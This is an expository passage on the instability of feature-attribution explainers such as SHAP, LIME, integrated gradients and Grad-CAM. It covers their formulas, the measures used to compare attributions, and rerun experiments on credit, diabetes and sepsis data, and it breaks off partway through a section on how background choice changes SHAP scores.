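# Instability of saliency, SHAP and LIME explanations under data and model perturbations

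## Feature attributions and how two of them are compared

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image, these numbers form a saliency map, which is a heat map over the pixels or regions. Methods for computing attributions are called explainers, and they include LIME, SHAP and a family of gradient-based methods. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify decisions, guide human reviewers and demonstrate compliance with regulation. An attribution is unstable when it changes substantially but the prediction does not, for instance when someone reruns the explainer, slightly changes the input or retrains the model.

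In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on German Credit, a public set of 988 loan applications with 16 features each. The network gave applicant 187 a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk, a confident refusal. They then ran a version of SHAP five times on the same trained network and the same application. One run gave the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the three main factors. Another gave three entirely different ones: savings, the checking account and credit history.

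| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
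| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Savings, the checking account and the credit amount each came first in at least one run. An applicant who wanted to know what to change before reapplying would get different advice depending on which run the lender kept. Applicant 187 is an extreme case, though. For the median applicant in the test set, three features reached the top three in at least four runs out of five.

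### From training data to a ranked list

Several steps lie between a lender's records and the list an applicant receives, and something can vary at each of them.

The first source of variation is the lender's training data. Hwang and colleagues trained on 790 of the 988 applications and kept 198 for testing, and a different split would have produced a somewhat different network. Training adds randomness because it usually starts from random weights and takes the rows in random order. Two training runs on identical data can therefore produce models that are about equally accurate but work differently inside or decide individual cases differently, which is called model multiplicity. The application can vary too, since rounding an income to the nearest hundred slightly changes the input. The explainer has settings that an analyst chooses, and in many cases it also makes random draws. Finally,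 software sorts the scores, usually by absolute size, and lists only the first few. The order of tied features depends on the sorting routine's convention.

For applicant 187, every step before the explainer stayed fixed. The differences came from the 100 rows of other applicants' data that SHAP uses for comparison, which were redrawn for each run. They probably also came from which feature combinations the software evaluated, since the random seed did not fully control that selection.

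### How the main explainers compute their scores

Write $f$ for the model's output, $x$ for an input with $d$ features and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$.

The gradient saliency map is the simplest case. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to a given image a linear function approximates its class score $S$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of $S$ with respect to the pixels. The map records, at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $I$, the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $c$:

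$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

A high value means a tiny change to that pixel would move the score a lot. The derivative describes how the score behaves only for images very close to this one, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output even though it is the only feature.

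Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$. The baseline represents the absence of signal; for images, it is often all black.

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the feature's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The standard version uses no random sampling, so rerunning it gives the same scores, but changing the baseline changes them.

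Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, uses the average as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

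$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and any finer detail in the heat map comes from interpolation.

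LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first split the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. LIME then makes random variations $z$ of the input by deleting words or greying out patches, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a linear function to the answers. Variations close to the original count for more. If $z'$ lists which parts remain in a variation, LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

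$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly distant variations lose influence. So that the explanation stays short, the procedure first picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fits weights for those alone. The weights are the scores. A second run draws other variations, which can alter both the weights and the choice of parts. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting, a judgement that later researchers went on to test.

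SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players here are the features. For any subset $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the values they have in $x$ and the remaining ones take their values from a row $Z$ of the background data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\, f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})$$

A feature's score is the amount it adds to $v$, averaged over all subsets of the other features:

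$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

With two features, Shapley values can be computed by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3). Here the only background row is (0, 0). The output is 0 with neither feature present, $\min(1,0)=0$ with only $x_1$, $\min(0,3)=0$ with only $x_2$, and 1 with both. In either order, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature gets ½ when averaged over the two orders.

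Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, instead attributes the full 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and so only $x_1$ changes the output. The results differ because the methods define a contribution differently, not because of error or noise in either calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

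If the background row is (2, 0) instead, the output with neither feature present is still 0, but with only $x_2$ present it is now $\min(2,3)=2$. When $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 2 and $x_1$ then contributes −1; when $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $x_2$ then contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives −½ for $x_1$ and 1½ for $x_2$. The scores still sum to 1, but the contribution of $x_1$ has changed sign even though the model and the input are the same.

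It therefore helps to define the target quantity as the exact number an explainer would return with unlimited computation, given its settings. Deliberately choosing another background changes the target quantity. If an analyst instead uses 100 random rows to represent the whole training set, the target stays fixed but each run estimates it imprecisely, and the variation between runs is explainer noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of this kind depends on choices such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the meaning of an absent feature. SHAP can fill in absent features with values from the background or, in a well-known alternative, with values that are plausible given the present features. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise.

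Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, and Hwang and colleagues allowed 1,024 for applicant 187. The original SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), introduced Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the solution equals the Shapley values. When it evaluates only a sample of subsets, the result is an estimate. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeExplainer, an algorithm that computes the values exactly and so avoids the variation caused by sampling subsets.

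### One prediction or the whole model

All the scores so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Some methods compute global scores directly, such as permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Others combine local scores into a global one. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, sum the local scores over all points in the training set, and *Explainable AI for Trees* also combines many local explanations to describe the model as a whole.

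A feature's global score depends on how its scores for individual cases are combined. A feature that adds 0.2 for half of the applicants and subtracts 0.2 for the other half has a signed average of zero and an average absolute score of 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter globally but not for a given case, or the reverse. Evidence about stability at one level doesn't carry over to the other. A global ranking can stay steady from run to run while the list for an individual applicant keeps changing, because errors in separate cases partly cancel in the total.

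### Measures of difference

Euclidean distance treats two attributions $\phi$ and $\phi'$ as points and measures how far apart they lie:

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

A distance of zero means the scores are identical. The distance is in the units of the model's output, so distances for a model that predicts probabilities cannot be compared with those for a model that predicts house prices.

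Rank correlation discards the sizes and compares the order. Spearman's version, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that two attributions rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. Both coefficients range from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal. They cover the whole list, including features that hardly affect the prediction and that readers tend to ignore.

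Practitioners mostly compare explanations by their top-ranked features. In interviews reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, or when the same top features appear in a different order or with opposite signs. Top-k overlap measures only whether the top features are the same. It is the number of features that two attributions share among their $k$ highest-ranked ones, divided by $k$. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives stricter variants that count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign, or both match. Checking the sign matters when software sorts features by absolute size, because a feature can then switch from favouring a loan to opposing it without changing rank.

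Many experiments use Jaccard similarity instead of top-k overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two top-k sets, so an overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$. For example, two top-3 lists with two features in common have an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which measure each paper uses.

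Rank-biased overlap sits between a cut-off and a full rank correlation. It computes the overlap $A_\ell$ at every depth $\ell$ of the list and averages these with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step down:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d A_d$$

Agreement at the top matters most, because a feature ranked first in both lists counts toward the overlap at every depth. Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/d$, which spreads the weight over most of the list.

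Saliency maps have thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels belong together, so researchers add two measures from image processing. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $a$ and $b$ window by window and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. Identical maps score 1, unrelated patterns score near 0, and a map compared with its own negative can score below 0. In windows where both maps are blank, the constants dominate and the value is close to 1, so two mostly blank maps can have a high SSIM even if they highlight different places.

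Intersection over union (IoU) compares the regions of two maps that lie above a threshold. It divides the area the regions share by the total area they cover, which is Jaccard similarity applied to pixels. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The result depends on the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of a map's maximum when they drew boxes around objects. A stricter threshold would leave smaller regions that are less likely to overlap.

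When the input changes, some researchers also divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input. The largest value of this ratio over nearby inputs is the local Lipschitz constant.

### What counts as a large difference

Suppose an explainer scores four features (0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.02) in one run and (0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.02) in the next. Two scores have changed by 0.02 each, so the Euclidean distance between the runs is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2}$, or about 0.028. Yet the top feature has dropped to third. The top-2 set is features 1 and 2 in the first run and features 2 and 3 in the second, so the sets have one feature in common out of three in total.

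Conversely, doubling every score in a list produces a Euclidean distance of 0.52, more than eighteen times as large, but the order stays the same, so all the rank measures show perfect agreement.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference level, and the agreement between two random rankings is a natural one. The table compares the two runs with what chance would give for four features. For the Euclidean distance, chance means assigning the same four scores to the features at random.

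| Measure | The two runs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.34 (root mean square) |
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.75) | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A rank-biased overlap of 0.66 is slightly lower than random lists would give. The Euclidean distance is less than a tenth of its chance level, which correctly reflects that the contributions have hardly changed and that feature 4 is negligible in both runs. But the ranking has changed, and an applicant who is told only the main reason sees the ranking and not the contributions. Hwang and colleagues found the same disagreement between distances and ranks in real credit data.

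Chance overlap also depends heavily on the number of features. Two random top-k lists drawn from $d$ features have an expected overlap of $k/d$. With 278 features, a top-3 overlap of 0.67 is strong evidence of agreement, because chance would give about 0.01. With four features, 0.67 is the lowest possible overlap, because any two sets of three share at least two features. Chance IoU similarly depends on region size. Two random regions that each cover half of an image have an IoU of about 0.33, while two that each cover a tenth have an IoU of about 0.05.

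Almost any explainer that responds to the model will agree with itself more than random rankings would, so Hwang and colleagues use a stricter standard. They simulate pairs of noisy copies of a single underlying ranking and use the average disagreement between copies as the threshold. For top-3 lists on German Credit, the threshold is a Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.298. All ten pairs of runs for applicant 187 exceed it, but replacing even one of three features gives a distance of 0.5, so this shows only that no two runs produced the same top three. Comparing the whole rankings is more informative. About 0.2% of simulated sets of five rankings disagreed as much as the five runs did. Hwang and colleagues tuned the simulation's noise level to roughly match the variation seen in practice, and they describe the thresholds as yardsticks, not significance tests.

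*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs a random explainer alongside the real ones to get a reference level. To examine why close scores swap places, it runs each explainer 50 times, treats each feature's score as a distribution, and measures how much the distributions of different features overlap. If the noise is normal and equally large for two features, the overlap depends only on the gap between their true scores divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the two errors are also independent, features with a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 come out in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. With a gap of 0.03, this happens in less than 2% of runs. In the illustration, features 1 to 3 can trade places under small noise, while feature 4 reliably stays last.

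The measures above compare attributions with each other. They do not measure faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes. An explainer that returned the same list for every input would score perfectly on all of them, even though its explanations would be worthless.

### Kinds of perturbation

The meaning of a difference between two attributions depends on what changed between them. If only the explainer's random draws changed, the difference is noise. If the model was retrained, the new model may actually use different features, and an attribution that stayed the same could be the misleading one. Retraining a model and then running a sampling explainer changes both the model and the random draws. Hwang and colleagues separate the two effects by using separate random seeds for training and for the background rows, and varying one seed while keeping the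 other fixed.

| Perturbation | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the explainer (explainer noise) | Random draws: background rows, feature subsets, LIME's variations | Model, input, settings |
| Changing the settings or the encoding | Baseline, choice of background data, kernel width, number of samples, or the way categories become columns | The case being explained; the model too, unless a new encoding requires retraining |
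| Switching to another explainer | The method and usually its target quantity | Model, input |
| Nudging the input (input sensitivity) | Input values, by a small amount | Model, explainer, settings and, by design, the prediction |
| Retraining on the same data (model multiplicity) | Random initial weights, order of the rows | Training data, training procedure, input, explainer and its settings |
| Resampling the training data | The rows that enter training, and so the model | Population, training procedure, explainer |
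| Updating the model or changing the population (explanation drift) | The model version, or the people and cases it is applied to | Task, type of explainer |

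## Running the explainer again on the same model and input

Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and the standard version of integrated gradients return the same scores every time they are run on the same model and input. Exact SHAP for tree models does too, as long as the analyst keeps the background rows fixed. LIME and most other versions of SHAP use random samples, so their scores usually differ between runs.

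### Where the random draws enter

LIME can use Lasso to select features one at a time. At each step, Lasso adds the feature most correlated with the part of the model's output that the features already chosen don't explain. If two features are about equally correlated with it, random variation in the sample determines which one Lasso adds, and every later choice depends on that one.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, isolated the selection step with the function $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, where the three features are independent and normally distributed. The function is linear and has no noise, so an ordinary regression would recover the three weights exactly from a few samples. With 1,000 samples, Lasso still picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs, so anyone asking for the top two features would have received the wrong pair in those runs.

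SHAP can draw both feature subsets and background rows. Sampling subsets is necessary only when there are many features: a budget of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of 10 features but only one in 64 of the subsets of 16 features. Background rows matter in either case. If the software evaluates every subset, a feature's score with $K$ background rows is the average of $K$ scores, each computed against a single row $z_k$:

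$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(z_k)$$

In the earlier example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3), the score of $x_1$ was ½ against the row (0, 0) and −½ against the row (2, 0). Suppose each of these rows makes up half of the training data. The target score of $x_1$ is then 0, and the single-row scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 random rows per run, the score has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$, and repeated runs give a positive score about as often as a negative one.

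### How many samples a ranking needs

Suppose that two scores are averages over $n$ samples, that each sample has a standard deviation of $s$, and that the errors of the two scores are independent. Each score has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between them has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true gap $g$ to equal $z$ standard errors, the explainer needs

$$n = \frac{2z^2s^2}{g^2}$$

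samples. With scores of 0.05 and 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $z = 1.96$, this gives $2 \times 3.84 \times 0.25 / 0.0001$, or about 19,200 samples. At that size, a run still puts the two features in the wrong order about 2.5% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it does so about a third of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples.

Errors in SHAP scores can't be assumed independent, because the same background rows enter every feature's score. In the $\min$ example, the two scores always sum to 1, so when one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. Compared with independent errors, this doubles the variance of the gap and therefore the number of samples needed. Errors that move in the same direction reduce both.

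### A sample size chosen by testing

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees on a public breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 variations per run, and kept five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order varied between runs.

In a separate set of 20 runs on one case, the same two features always took the first two places, but their order varied. The average Jaccard similarity for the top feature alone was 0.61, which corresponds to one of them leading in 15 runs and the other in 5. For the top five features, it was 0.59.

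Their remedy, S-LIME, adds a statistical test to each step of the selection. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the two best candidates with the unexplained part of the output, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of their difference for a single sample. S-LIME accepts the leading candidate only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile for the chosen error rate $\alpha$. The factor of 2 is there because the test concerns whether a repeat run would give the same order, and a repeat run has its own sampling error. With the figures from the example above, and again using 1.96, the rule would therefore require about 38,400 samples instead of 19,200. If the gap falls short, reaching only $Z_p$ on the same scale, S-LIME raises the number of samples to

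$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts the selection again. A gap that reaches half the required size leads to four times as many samples.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 breast cancer cases and on 50 patients from a sepsis dataset. The sepsis model was a neural network that took as input 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME selected from 600 features. The table shows average Jaccard similarity over 20 runs per case.

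| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The single breast cancer case was therefore less stable than most. The sepsis figures are more worrying, since plain LIME named a different top feature in nearly half of the pairs of runs. S-LIME was considerably more stable, but it could use up to 10,000 variations per explanation for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, against 1,000 for plain LIME.

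Those caps are necessary because two features with equal local effects would otherwise keep the procedure running forever. Once the required number of samples exceeds the cap, S-LIME draws the maximum and completes the selection without testing. The method also does not guarantee the whole list, because it compares only the top two candidates at each step and does not correct for testing several steps in a row. With an error rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one error in five steps could be up to about 25%. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that tests the top candidate against all the others, but they left it out of their experiments because it required more computation and they saw no loss of performance without it.

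### Stability indices and intervals

To check whether a LIME explanation would change on a rerun, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose running LIME several times and computing two indices, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common (top-k overlap), averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's weight overlap, averaged over features.

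The indices were tested on a model trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. The model had 20 features, and LIME was run ten times per case with seven features per explanation. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. When both the kernel width and the regression penalty were unsuitable, the ten explanations of one borrower disagreed, while better settings gave consistent ones.

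Two random choices of 7 features out of 20 share 35% of their features on average, so a Variables Stability Index of 35 in that case means no agreement beyond chance. The Coefficients Stability Index can be high even when the weights vary a lot. If the confidence intervals are accurate, the intervals from two independent runs overlap more than 99% of the time at any sample size, because smaller samples produce wider intervals. A high value therefore shows only that the weights vary no more than the statistical formula predicts.

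*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses the indices to search for the most stable LIME settings that still fit the model well locally. Zhou and colleagues point out that this search changes the kernel width but does not improve stability at any given width.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure uncertainty from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, give each weight a probability distribution and report a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability. With 100 variations, the intervals for one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 variations, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature.

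The intervals were roughly as reliable as they should be. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 variations and checked how often these contained the value obtained from 10,000 variations. Across 13 datasets and image classes, the share ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP.

With the same variations and weighting, the central estimates are identical to those of LIME or Kernel SHAP, so the Bayesian versions reveal the noise without reducing it. (Slack and colleagues also report a 53% average gain in stability, but this concerns slightly altered inputs and not reruns.) The intervals do help in deciding how many variations to draw. For an interval that extends $W$ on either side of the estimate, the total is approximately

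$$N = \frac{4s^2z^2}{\bar\pi W^2}$$

where $s^2$ is now the weighted average squared error of the linear fit and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight that LIME gives a variation. As in the earlier formula, halving the width quadruples the sample. The error $s^2$ is larger where the model is less linear, so the requirement varies between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 additional variations at the lowest level of certainty, and up to 20,000 at higher levels. A fixed default number of samples will be wasteful for some inputs and far too small for others.

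### Repeated SHAP runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. Besides German Credit, they used a diabetes dataset of 392 patients, a census dataset on the incomes of 45,960 people in Virginia (ACS Income), and Give Me Some Credit, which records whether 45,000 borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on each dataset. One of the networks was the FT-Transformer, a model for tabular data that also produced the refusal of applicant 187. They ran SHAP five times on every test case, with 100 random background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

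With at least 100 background rows, the Euclidean distance between two runs of a neural network's explanations exceeded its reference level in at most 0.2% of comparisons on every dataset. But for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons.

This contrast comes partly from the thresholds. For distances, Hwang and colleagues take 0.4 as the total size of the scores and compute how far apart two random allocations of that total would lie. With ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, which is a large change for scores that add up to 0.4. For rankings, replacing one of the top three features is enough to exceed the threshold, as happened for applicant 187. The threshold for distances is therefore much more lenient. The finding that rankings change while scores barely move still holds, but the two percentages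 do not measure the size of this effect on a common scale.

Changes in the leading feature can be interpreted without a reference level. The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer with random background rows, including an additional experiment on a heart arrhythmia dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases in which the five runs did not all agree |
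|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36.0% | 54.8% |

Two random rankings of ten features would have different top features 90% of the time, so the explanations for Give Me Some Credit are far from random. But 42.9% is a serious failure rate for a lender who must state the main reason for a decision. The software evaluated all 1,024 subsets of the ten features on this dataset, so the variation comes from the choice of 100 rows. The variation on Arrhythmia has several causes, because the software sampled subsets as well as rows and kept only ten features per explanation, a selection step like LIME's. Two runs typically shared only about half of their ten selected features (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34).

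#### Model or explainer

To find out how much of the disagreement came from the explainer, Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with the explainer's seed fixed. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, though not for every model. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, rerunning SHAP caused more.

A plausible reason is that 36,000 training rows constrain the model much more than a few hundred do, so fewer different models fit the data. The explainer used 100 background rows in both cases, so its noise did not shrink with the model's. Four datasets that differ in many other ways cannot establish that size is the cause, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim it. Whatever the cause, the share of explainer noise depends on how many background rows the analyst uses.

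#### Confident predictions

Explanations can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores for confident predictions moved less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller and closer together, so small movements could still reorder them. On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for confident predictions were at least as unstable as those for uncertain ones for several kinds of model.

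This can happen because SHAP scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the background. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.7% of borrowers fell behind. If the model's average output is also about 0.067, the ten scores sum to −0.047 for a confident prediction of 0.02 and to 0.433 for a prediction of 0.5. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, the scores for the confident prediction are close together. Hwang and colleagues also suggest closely packed scores as an explanation, but they did not test whether the imbalance in the data was responsible.

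### Repeatable answers to the wrong question

Hwang and colleagues tried three alternatives to random background rows. One, called Compress Then Explain, selects a set of rows that matches the distribution of the training data as closely as possible. It reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit but did not reduce it on German Credit or Diabetes. Another draws equal numbers of rows from five bands of predicted probability.

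K-Means was much more repeatable than either. It groups the training data into 100 clusters and uses the cluster centres as the background, after rounding each value to the nearest one that occurs in the data. Its runs hardly differed from one another, but when Hwang and colleagues compared them with SHAP scores computed from the full training data on Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, K-Means was in many cases further off than the other methods. This comparison is reliable for the tree models but not for the neural networks, whose outputs did not always match between the two sets of runs.

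A stable background can still give the wrong scores. An example is $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) again, where half of the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (4, 0). The score of $x_1$ is ½ against the first kind of row and −1 against the second, so its correct value is −¼. A single cluster centre would be (2, 0), which gives −½ in every run. Rounding the 2 to a value in the data would give ½ or −1, both further from the correct value. The error arises because a centre is an average of rows, and a nonlinear model's output for an average row generally differs from its average output over the rows.

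Fixing the random seed gives similar false reassurance. Every run then draws the same samples and returns the same list, with the same sampling error.

### Whether more computation solves the problem

Defenders of these methods can fairly argue that explainer noise is only sampling error, which a careful analyst would reduce by using more samples. The experiments largely support this argument, but only with respect to sampling error. On Diabetes, disagreement fell to almost zero once SHAP used all 313 training rows. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of FT-Transformer comparisons with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%.

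Computation grows with the number of rows, though. With 1,024 subsets and 100 rows, SHAP needs about 102,000 model outputs to explain one decision. With 1,600 rows it needs 1.6 million, and with all 36,000 training rows about 37 million. On German Credit, the top-three sets for the neural networks still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons even with all 790 training rows, probably because the software continued to sample subsets. For tree models, an exact algorithm avoids most of this computation.

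Taking more samples also helps little when two features are nearly tied. If their scores are 0.0500 and 0.0499, the formula above requires about 192 million samples to order them reliably. An exact calculation would order them the same way every time, but the feature given to the applicant as the main reason would then depend on a difference of 0.0001. Reporting them as tied would be more honest. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting a table over several runs, like the one for applicant 187. They treat features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs as a stable core, and say that this cut-off is illustrative and not a validated safety threshold.

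Computation also cannot determine which quantity an explainer should target. If two lenders explain the same refusal with exact SHAP, one using all past applicants as the background and the other using only those it approved, each will get the same list on every run, but the main reasons can differ between the two lists.

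## Changing the explainer's settings or the encoding of the features

The two lenders at the end of the last section disagree because their backgrounds give SHAP different target quantities. A linear model shows this most clearly. If $f(x)=\beta\cdot x+b$ and SHAP fills in absent features independently of the present ones, the score of feature $i$ is exactly

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background data. Suppose a lender's risk score is $2m-0.1w$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $w$ is income in thousands. An applicant has missed three payments and earns 40,000. If past applicants missed two payments and earned 45,000 on average, missed payments score 2 and income scores 0.5. If the background contains only approved applicants, who missed one payment and earned 90,000 on average, the scores are 4 and 5. The main reason for the refusal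 changes from missed payments to income. The first list explains why this person is riskier than the average applicant, and the second why they are riskier than the average successful one.

An analyst can distinguish such a change from explainer noise by raising the number of samples under both settings. If the gap between the two results shrinks towards zero, it was noise, but if it settles at another value, here 2 for missed payments and 4.5 for income, the explainer is estimating a different quantity under each setting.

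### Filling in absent features

The formula above holds for independent filling. The conditional alternative uses only values that are plausible given the present features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

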